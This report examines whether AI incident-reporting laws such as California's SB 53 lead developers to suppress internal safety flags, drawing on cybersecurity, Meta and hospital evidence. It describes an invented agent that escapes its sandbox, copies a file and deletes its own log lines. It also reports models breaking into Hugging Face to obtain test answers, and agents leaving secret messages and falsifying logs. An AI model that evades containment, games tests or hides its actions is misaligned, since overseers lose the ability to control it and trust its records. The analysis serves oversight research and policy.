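# Detecting legal filtering of safety escalation channels at frontier AI developers

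## How a safety concern travels inside an AI developer, and what the reporting laws change

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the largest general-purpose AI models. Their staff are often the first to see a model misbehave. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires these companies to tell the state about certain serious incidents within a fixed time. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Legal obligations to inform a public authority about an incident by a deadline are called reporting duties.

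Reporting duties are meant to get information out of companies, but they may also discourage people from raising concerns internally. Once a written warning can start a reporting deadline or become evidence in court, managers and lawyers have a reason to prefer fewer or milder warnings. Legal filtering means discouraging, rerouting, rewording or downgrading safety concerns to limit legal exposure. There is little direct evidence of it from AI developers, and much of the relevant research comes from hospitals, nuclear plants, aviation and cybersecurity. Detecting it at an AI company first requires knowing where a concern goes after someone raises it.

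### The path of one flag

Suppose an engineer at a large developer leaves an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself) working overnight in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. On Monday morning the engineer finds that the agent used a stray password to reach a company server outside the sandbox, copied a file, and deleted the lines of its own log that showed the visit. The server's log still shows it. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. So far the only records are the two logs, which software wrote automatically.

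The engineer then posts a message in the team's chat saying that the agent got out of the sandbox last night and hid the escape. That message is a flag, which means a safety concern that a staff member raises inside the company, in any form. It is the first record written by a person, and it has an author, a time and a claim about what the agent did. A colleague opens a ticket in the tracking system, which adds a title, a category and an owner. On Wednesday someone on the safety team grades the ticket for severity and writes a line or two explaining the grade.

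If the grade is high enough, the ticket goes to the company's lawyers, who decide whether any law requires a report. Their memo will probably fall under legal privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold from courts and regulators its confidential communications with lawyers for legal advice. Executives or a board committee hear about the event last, perhaps as one row in a quarterly slide deck, and the minutes note that they were told. Escalation means passing the flag upward to people with the power to act on it. The escalation record is the set of messages, tickets, drafts, edits, decisions and dates that this process produces.

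A sentence about hiding may have become a number in a severity column by the time it reaches the board. This can happen without any impropriety, since a board cannot read every ticket.

OpenAI has published a similar route in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists employee escalation among the ways the company may detect an incident, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and the press. Staff then assess whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notify internal teams. Response teams look for the root cause, and the company analyses whether it is legally required to report the incident. The framework's incident section does not specify who makes that legal decision or how long each step may take.

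OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers concerns that the ordinary route does not settle. It encourages staff to raise AI safety concerns first in research, product and launch discussions, because resolving them takes a lot of context. Staff can go at any time to the Compliance team or to an anonymous Integrity Line, which the company introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance tracks each concern and reviews it with subject experts. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or escalate the concern to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

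Under the same policy, this review is not "a formal investigation", whereas an employee who reports misconduct gets an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. A misconduct complaint should therefore leave a file of findings, while a safety concern may leave little more than a note that the review has ended. The policy also helps preserve a record by counting the use of non-approved communication channels as misconduct, so an engineer who moved the discussion to a private messaging app would be breaking the rules.

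Outsiders can make few comparisons with other companies' policies. In a survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI gave a public link to its policy, xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI, which campaigns for published policies and so has a stake in the finding, reports that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employers' whistleblowing policies.

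### What SB 53 requires

The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers carry most of the obligations. The Act may cover few companies. In January 2026, Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as large. Anthropic has nonetheless published a compliance framework under the Act.

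Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The Act recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
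4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

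The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes lawmakers made to an earlier draft to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The limit to actual harm puts most near misses outside the reporting duty. The engineer's flag can qualify only under the fourth category. There the outcome depends on whether deleting log lines was deception and whether one copied file shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and careful lawyers could disagree about both.

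The developer has 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act's definitions do not include "discovering", and the reporting section does not specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose the lawyers in the invented case conclude on the Friday of the following week, 11 days after the engineer's message, that the event is reportable. The company's report is due four days after that Friday if the engineer's discovery counts as the company's, or 15 days after it, on day 26, if discovery means the lawyers' conclusion.

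The report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Act exempts these reports from California's public records law. Large developers must also send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A large developer that fails to report an incident, or breaks its own published safety framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

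The Act also requires a large developer to provide a reasonable internal process through which a "covered employee" can anonymously disclose information that they believe in good faith indicates either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director whom the disclosure accuses.

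Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI finds the phrase unclear, since it could include everyone who works on information security or only the people assigned to catastrophic risk. An engineer who runs coding agents may or may not be covered, although the Institute thinks any employee can most likely use the channel to report a breach of the law. Contractors are not protected, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, but an employee who suffers it can also sue for damages.

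The first official figures are due in two yearly reports to the Legislature and the Governor, required starting on 1 January 2027. The Office must provide anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from covered employees.

### The July 2026 incident

A case tested the definition within a year. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the testing. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its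 part on 21 July.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the event against each part of the definition and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that had not occurred. For the fourth, they thought the deception element was arguably met. The event happened during an evaluation, but this arguably did not exclude it, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest element to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured.

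State officials took the same view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month an outside investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. Those findings make the deception element easier to satisfy than it looked in July, but they give less support to the catastrophic-risk element. In September the Office was still defending a narrow reading of SB 53. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

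The event harmed Hugging Face, so it was more than a near miss. But it fell outside the reporting duty, which lawmakers wrote to cover deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses. A company could therefore be completely candid in handling every flag and still send the state no reports.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law, as Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal would cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. It would cover the July break-in but not the invented agent, which reached only its own developer's server. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, also concluded that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about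 serious incidents.

On 7 December 2026 lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) covers another bill, AB 1. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) also reports a proposal to station independent auditors inside developers. These bills are at the very start of a session, and the 2025 definition still appears to be the law.

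### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Arnold and Llerena report that New York and Illinois use California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the same near misses are excluded. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that RAISE also lacks the whistleblower protections common in other frameworks. New York developers will therefore have less time to decide whether an incident must be reported, and staff who think the decision is wrong will have less protection under the Act.

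The European reporting duty comes from the EU AI Act and a Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Kodama and Chen give its deadlines as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must report again at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement in August 2026. A break-in like July's seems to fit the European list better than California's, because a serious breach counts even without deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

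### Why the duty can reward not knowing

Under SB 53 the deadline runs from discovery, so a company can delay the deadline by delaying discovery. It can do this by monitoring its agents less closely, so that nobody sees the server log, or by keeping a ticket "under investigation" for a month. It can also keep the matter out of writing, so that the engineer knows what happened but no message shows when the company knew.

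Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company must report only what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by skipping it or doing it badly. SB 53's quarterly summaries seem vulnerable to this problem, since the Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal-use risk without prescribing how thorough one must be.

Other incentives run the opposite way. A large developer that publishes a procedure for handling incidents is legally bound to follow it. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report can go to the Attorney General with legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this gives the company a reason to tell staff when it has filed a report. Companies also have an engineering reason to find out if their sandboxes leak.

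The fine alone is probably too small to change much, since $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer just over the revenue threshold. Lawsuits are a larger risk, because a message saying that the agent "hid it" could help to prove what the company knew and when. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. These incentives don't establish that any developer has filtered its flags, but they suggest that pressure to filter would fall on the earliest and frankest records.

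### Four forms of legal filtering

Legal filtering can take four forms, and the engineer's flag could meet any of them.

A manager may ask the engineer to phone about such concerns in future, so that nobody writes the safety flag down and the only trace is in the machine logs. The company may instead require the engineer to send the flag to a lawyer as a request for legal advice, which preserves the wording but probably keeps it from a regulator under privilege. Someone may also reword the flag, changing "Got out of the sandbox and hid it" to "unexpected network access, log entries incomplete". That edit removes the deception on which SB 53's fourth category depends. Or the safety team may leave the wording alone but grade the ticket just below the level at which lawyers and executives would see it.

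Each of these can look exactly like honest triage, the ordinary sorting of serious flags from minor ones. Most flags probably deserve a low grade. A routine clean-up may have deleted the missing log lines, in which case "hid it" was wrong and somebody should have corrected it. Companies also have good reasons to ask lawyers for advice. The handling is legal filtering if the motive was legal, meaning that the team would have written or graded the flag differently had it carried no legal consequences, but a single ticket rarely shows the motive.

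Retaliation differs from filtering because it targets the person who raised the concern. OpenAI defines it as adverse action against people for using their rights under its policy, or action meant to discourage them or others from speaking up, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. A company can filter a flag while thanking and promoting the engineer who raised it, and rules against retaliation would not apply. SB 53 forbids policies and contracts that prevent covered employees from disclosing catastrophic dangers to their superiors, but a manager who asks an employee to phone instead of writing does not prevent disclosure.

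People who want to detect legal filtering hold four main views, and many hold more than one. The first is that counts of reports and near misses will reveal it, and the second is that staff surveys will reveal it. The third is that outsiders must read the raw records. The fourth is that protecting reports will achieve more than inspecting them.

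## What happens to written warnings when lawyers manage legal risk

All four views depend on legal filtering leaving some trace. No public case shows what that trace looks like at a frontier AI developer, so the clearest examples come from elsewhere. In cybersecurity, lawyers now run many investigations into break-ins. At Meta, lawyers edited research on teenagers while states were investigating the company. Meta also builds large AI models, but that dispute was about Instagram and Facebook.

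### Breach investigations in cybersecurity

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with people who deal with cyberattacks, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators (who work out how an attacker got in). It reports that lawyers often coordinate the whole response, including directing the company's staff, hiring the investigators and dealing with regulators. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49 per cent of its investigations in 2020.

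These lawyers frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences. They restrict investigators' direct contact with the client, insist on investigators who know little about the client's network, and strictly limit who inside the company sees the findings. Increasingly, they ask for no final report. They also routinely refuse to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. One investigator recalled a client's lawyer who "was there to protect the brand", specialised in real estate and had no idea about the security standards for payment cards.

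The way courts decide what a company may withhold helps explain the instructions. Privilege can cover an investigator's messages if a lawyer hired the investigator to help give legal advice. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects documents that a company prepares because it reasonably expects a lawsuit. A company can lose both protections if a judge decides that the investigation served an ordinary business purpose. Judges look at who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, who else worked with them, what they wrote and who received it. A list of repairs addressed to the IT department looks like ordinary business, so a cautious lawyer leaves it out, which also reduces what the company must hand over if the judge orders disclosure anyway.

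Suppose the developer in the invented case handled the sandbox escape this way. A law firm would hire an outside specialist to find out how the agent got the stray password. The specialist would tell the lawyers by phone, and the engineer's team might never hear the answer. The company could then meet every reporting deadline and still leave other passwords where an agent could find them.

Schwarcz and colleagues trace the practice partly to state breach-notification laws. The first breaches that companies had to disclose under these laws mostly involved personal data. Legal fees and settlements were among the largest costs, so insurers wanted lawyers involved from the start. The practice then spread to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, although these led to fewer lawsuits. The notification laws also require companies to disclose only limited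 information, so a company that keeps the rest out of court may avoid much of the damage to its reputation and the attention from regulators. Schwarcz and colleagues also suggest, more cynically, that the emphasis on confidentiality helps the lawyers stay in charge.

SB 53 creates a similar gap between the short report it requires and the full escalation record that a lawsuit could expose.

Sixty interviews can show that a practice exists and why people follow it, but not how common it is. A year earlier, *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) had said it was not entirely clear how far the emphasis on privilege changed investigations. The interviews also mostly concern what companies write once they know about an incident, so they are weaker evidence about whether an employee raises a concern in the first place.

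### Meta's research on teenagers

In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn, a former virtual reality researcher at Meta, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research into harm to children. Meta rejected the allegations. A separate dispute over four internal documents has since revealed much more detail.

The District of Columbia sued Meta under its consumer protection law in October 2023. Meta handed over four documents during discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, and took them back in 2025, claiming privilege. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes their contents. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study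 that showed what Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use those parts. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers, and the fourth a presentation for executives.

Judge Yvonne Williams ruled on 23 October 2025 that Meta could not withhold the documents. She relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, under the District's law, certain other serious misconduct. She noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research specifically to limit Meta's potential liability. But she found only probable cause, and she wrote in a footnote to the order that whether Meta actually committed misconduct on its lawyers' advice was not before her. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research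 findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) sets out the federal court's reasoning. The lawyers' suggested changes to one study proposal never reached the final text. Their changes to a slide deck did, but Meta had kept the earlier versions, so anyone with both could find the changes by comparing them. The judge ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions but let it keep the messages about legal advice private. He also warned that his ruling would have no basis if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

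Williams refused to reconsider her order, and in July 2026 the District's Court of Appeals declined to overturn it. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the appeal judges would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, so their refusal was not a finding that she was right.

The slide deck came up again on 25 August 2026, at a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which a group of states was suing Meta. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers overruled the earlier federal decision on an internal chat about the deck because she considered the lawyers' comments business advice, not legal advice. The jury then saw the designers' messages to one another from 7 July 2023. The deck was for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and another senior executive. One company lawyer had begun to edit it,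 and at least five more joined in. MLex (2026) reports that the lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents "are worried about social media" to one that they "care deeply" about it.

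Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, asked, "Does legal not want us to share them at all?" A colleague guessed that the lawyers "don't want a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She then pasted in a lawyer's instruction to get the deck "buttoned up" so that it created no litigation risk for the two executives.

Fogu gave the jury a milder account, saying he thought "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, he had been surprised because nobody had previously told him to hide data from leadership, but he was eventually allowed to give the executives the figures "vocally". The figures also remained in reports linked from the deck. Fogu said the meeting led to Instagram's teen accounts, which have stronger default protections. Mosseri testified that the lawyers' instruction was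 news to him and that he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information.

Meta and the states settled the next day for up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement needed court approval. The jury therefore never decided whether the edits were improper. Disputes over privilege continued in related lawsuits. On 22 September a judge ordered Meta to re-examine 300 documents it had marked as privileged, Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", shorthand for attorney-client privilege.

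The deck is the best-documented example of a company's lawyers softening a safety warning on its way to executives, even if the executives learned the figures another way. The warning was filtered in two ways, as the lawyers changed the wording and part of the message was spoken instead of written. The case also suggests how hard motive is to prove. Comparing the old and new versions of a slide shows what changed, but the reason appeared only in a private chat. The states had to sue to get the full chat, which they received just over three years after the designers wrote it.

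### The case for the lawyers

*Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and the business group NetChoice filed in support of Meta, makes a strong argument that edits like these are usually ordinary legal work. Employees write loosely. One person's guess can read like the company's conclusion, and someone with no legal training may write "this is negligence" in their notes. A lawyer who asks the author to label a guess as a guess makes the record more accurate. That matters at AI developers, where people often attribute intentions to a model before anyone has worked out what happened.

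Privilege can also bring out facts that would otherwise stay hidden. An engineer who left a password in a sandbox may admit it to a lawyer only if the conversation will stay confidential. The two groups warn that companies will speak less openly to their lawyers if they can't predict which conversations a court will protect. They cite the Los Angeles court that rejected the crime-fraud argument in January. It held that lawyers may advise on the direction of research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

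Some of the restrictions at Meta may have had little to do with lawsuits. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked internal research to the press. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that, according to Mosseri's testimony, Instagram afterwards moved sensitive research on teenagers to a single team and reduced access to it across the company. A colleague in the 2023 chat thought the edits were meant "to avoid more facebook files", the press's name for Haugen's leak. A company may edit its documents in much the same way to avoid embarrassment as to reduce legal risk, but only edits made to reduce legal risk are legal filtering.

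Accuracy is a better justification for changing loose wording than for removing the figures. Fogu defended the removal by pointing out that the executives could find the figures elsewhere, which doesn't show that they were wrong, and the reason given in the chat was litigation risk. But lawyers suing Meta chose which messages to show the jury, and thousands of unremarkable edits would never have reached a courtroom. One way to tell correction from filtering is to check whether a large set of edits only weakens warnings, since lawyers who care only about accuracy should sometimes strengthen them.

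Gonzalez Rogers suggested a way to compare versions without opening the lawyers' messages. If a lawyer tells a researcher in confidence to change report A, and the company publishes it as A1, the researcher can testify about what was in A while the conversation stays private. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports the example, along with her view that lawyers' comments on ongoing research are business advice and not privileged. She said California's state courts apply a different standard, so whether a developer must disclose its escalation record could depend on which court hears the case.

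### Whether a reporting duty makes people quieter

A duty to report could also lead staff to flag more. If a company has 15 days to report an incident, its executives want to hear about it on the first day, and the obvious precaution is to order every team to pass on possible incidents at once. Cybersecurity offers some support for this, since a company that calls a lawyer as soon as it suspects a breach at least gets the problem quickly to someone with influence.

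A developer can flag more incidents while also filtering more of what it writes about them. For example, it could escalate twice as many incidents as before but write half as much about each. Anyone who counted only the escalations would conclude that the law had made the company more open.

Measuring the overall effect would require counts of internal reports at the same companies before and after a duty took effect, preferably alongside counts from similar companies that the duty did not cover. No such study appears to exist for breach-notification laws or AI incident laws. Schwarcz and colleagues had no baseline from before the notification laws. They cite an unpublished manuscript by Paul Vaaler and Brad Greenwood, but it examines whether those laws reduce the number of breaches.

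Danish aviation is a closer comparison. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents, and reports from air traffic controllers rose sharply. But the same law made the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment, so the rise can't be attributed to the duty alone. SB 53's protections are narrower, and they do not stop a court from using the company's internal messages.

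SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so comparing the number of flags before and after the Act requires a count from 2025. A developer that didn't keep one would have to reconstruct it from old tickets and messages.

### Traces to look for

The cases suggest several signs an indicator could track, most of them visible only in the escalation record. Version histories are especially useful because they preserve the wording an edit replaced. Records of who opened or changed a document can also help. In August 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce such data for dozens of trial exhibits, according to Law360's *Meta Must Produce Collaborator Metadata In Addiction Suits*. An increase in lawyers copied on messages is easy to count, but the reason for it matters. The US Justice Department accused Google of using its "Communicate with Care" training to teach staff to add lawyers to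 sensitive emails to keep them secret.

No public study appears to have measured any of these traces at an AI developer. Neither the breach study nor the Meta documents contain a clear case of someone lowering a severity grade for legal reasons, so the table's row on severity grades is based on reasoning alone.

| Form of filtering | Trace | Example from another field | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
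| Nobody writes the flag down | Fewer written reports, although automatic logs show as many incidents as before | Cybersecurity: lawyers ask investigators for no final report | Staff fix small problems without opening a ticket |
| Nobody writes the flag down | More oral briefings, with no notes afterwards | Social media: Instagram staff could give executives the removed figures aloud | A call is faster in an emergency |
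| The flag goes to a lawyer as a request for advice | More lawyers copied in, and at an earlier stage | Cybersecurity: outside lawyers hire the investigators and control who sees the findings | A new law raises real legal questions |
| Someone rewords the flag | Vaguer wording, or figures that disappear between drafts | Social media: "worried" became "care deeply" | The first wording was wrong |
| The safety team grades the flag too low | Late edits to severity grades, especially after a lawyer joins the ticket | None in these cases | New evidence showed the incident was minor |

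## The view that report counts and near-miss ratios will show it

Proponents of this view would look for legal filtering in numbers from a company's own ticketing system, such as how many flags staff raise in a quarter and how many of those concern near misses. They assume that every organisation doing difficult work has problems all the time. If so, a company that records many flags, most of them minor, has staff who notice problems and pass them on, while one that records very few has probably stopped hearing about them.

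The argument is strongest for near misses. When an AI agent deletes a customer's database, the customer complains and someone at the developer has to record it, but when an agent gets out of a sandbox and does no damage, the engineer who noticed can fix the hole without writing a report. Near-miss reports should therefore be the first to disappear when staff become cautious. SB 53 may add to this, since it rarely requires a developer to report a near miss, but a written record of one could still turn up in a lawsuit.

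In 2009, the National Patient Safety Agency told hospitals in England that organisations with "high and consistent levels of incident reporting" were more likely to show other features of a strong safety culture. In March of that year, it began publishing a summary of incident reports for each NHS trust (a body that runs one or more public hospitals).

### Six measures and their formulas

| Measure | Formula | Change that could point to filtering |
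|---|---|---|
| Flags per 100 staff per quarter | Flags raised in the quarter ÷ average number of staff × 100 | Fall |
| Near-miss ratio | Near misses reported ÷ harmful events reported | Fall |
| Share of anonymous reports | Reports with no name attached ÷ all reports × 100 | Rise |
| Share of named reporters | Reports whose handlers know the author's name ÷ all reports × 100 | Fall |
| Time from event to report | Date of the first written flag − date of the event (median) | Longer |
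| Share graded just below the reportable line | Flags graded one level below the line ÷ all graded flags × 100 | Rise |

The anonymous and named shares need not add up to 100 per cent, because some reports may be confidential, meaning that the office that receives them knows who wrote them but the people who handle them do not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that fear of being identified is a main reason people stay quiet. They cite healthcare research in which this fear also affected hospitals' internal systems when the law required named reports to go to government afterwards. People suspect a similar mechanism at AI developers. But a rising anonymous share can also mean that staff have just learned that an anonymous line exists.

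The time from event to report is ambiguous too. Staff who talk to a manager before writing anything will report later, while managers worried about SB 53's 15-day deadline may push them to report sooner. The median time also rises when somebody finds an old event in the logs and reports it.

For the last measure, the internal grade at which a flag goes to the lawyers is a more useful threshold than SB 53's own, which hardly any flags come near. Suppose a developer grades flags from 1 to 5 and sends grade 4 and above to its lawyers. Before the law, 60 of its 400 flags were grade 3 and 40 were grade 4. Afterwards, 80 of 400 are grade 3 and 20 are grade 4. The total is unchanged, but the share just below the threshold has risen from 15 to 20 per cent.

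Each form of filtering affects these numbers differently. If nobody writes flags down, volume falls. If staff send flags to lawyers as requests for advice, volume falls only if the company leaves those requests out of the count. If someone downgrades a harmful event to a near miss, the near-miss ratio goes up, which looks like an improvement. Rewording changes none of the six unless the milder wording also leads to a lower grade.

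### Evidence from hospitals

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) set out to show that better-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two American teaching hospitals for six months. Trained investigators counted errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. In a separate survey, 159 of 289 staff members answered questions about their unit and its nurse manager.

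The detected error rate ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days, and better-led units had higher rates. The correlation between errors and the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means both measures rank the units identically. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. That ranking was very close to the ranking by errors, though one unit was clearly out of place.

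Good managers presumably do not cause drug errors, so Edmondson concluded that their staff were more willing to report errors. Her best evidence is that coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, with errors that the chart review also found. One would expect this difference if leadership mainly changed what people reported.

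However, Edmondson studied only eight units and acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected. A direct survey measure of willingness to report also fell short of her threshold for significance. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, she describes the effect as local to work groups of roughly four to twenty people. For an AI developer, this suggests counting flags by team, since a combined total could include many flags from one team and hide that another has stopped raising them.

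Two larger studies used England's National Reporting and Learning System, which collects incident reports from NHS hospitals. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) covered all of England's acute hospitals over 18 months. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff-survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims. A smaller share of their reports concerned slips, trips and falls, which suggests their staff were also reporting less obvious incidents. But reporting rates had no apparent link to death rates.

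Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, were more negative and advised against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. They examined 5.9 million reports from 148 trusts and compared the trusts using the reports from 2011, when the median trust had 5.87 for every 100 admissions. The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate was −0.01, and there was no significant link with patients' ratings of their care either. The links with staff attitudes were statistically significant but weak: 0.26 for staff who felt that the trust encouraged reporting, and −0.18 for staff who thought it punished people involved in incidents. They also write that trusts with more reports faced fewer negligence claims, but this relationship is not statistically significant in their tables.

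The missing link to death rates matters less for detecting legal filtering than it does for patients, because flag counts only need to track people's willingness to speak, not how dangerous a developer's models are. Both studies suggest that report counts weakly track this willingness. A correlation of 0.26 leaves more than 90 per cent of the variation in the hospitals' rankings unexplained, so ranking two AI developers by their flag counts would be close to guesswork. The correlations also compare different hospitals, so they do not show whether reports at a single hospital fall when its staff become more afraid, which is the comparison that matters most here.

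The English figures also show that report counts can rise sharply without a comparable rise in how dangerous or candid hospitals are. The system received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and more than a million in a single year by 2013. More hospitals had joined, and Hutchinson and colleagues found that reporting rose with the time since a hospital connected. The internal channel that SB 53 requires should probably show the same early growth, so a count that stayed flat through its first two years might be a worse sign than it seemed.

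Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' files which found that the English reporting system had captured only about 5 per cent of the errors that harmed patients. When staff report only one event in twenty, a small change in their reporting habits can double the count even if the wards are just as dangerous as before.

### Hotline reports at American companies

Evidence from companies other than hospitals also gives the view some support. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports that people, mostly employees, had made at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, through internal hotlines run by NAVEX Global, which supplied the data. Companies with more reports later faced fewer fines and lawsuits, and the sums were smaller, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more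 reports simply meant more wrongdoing.

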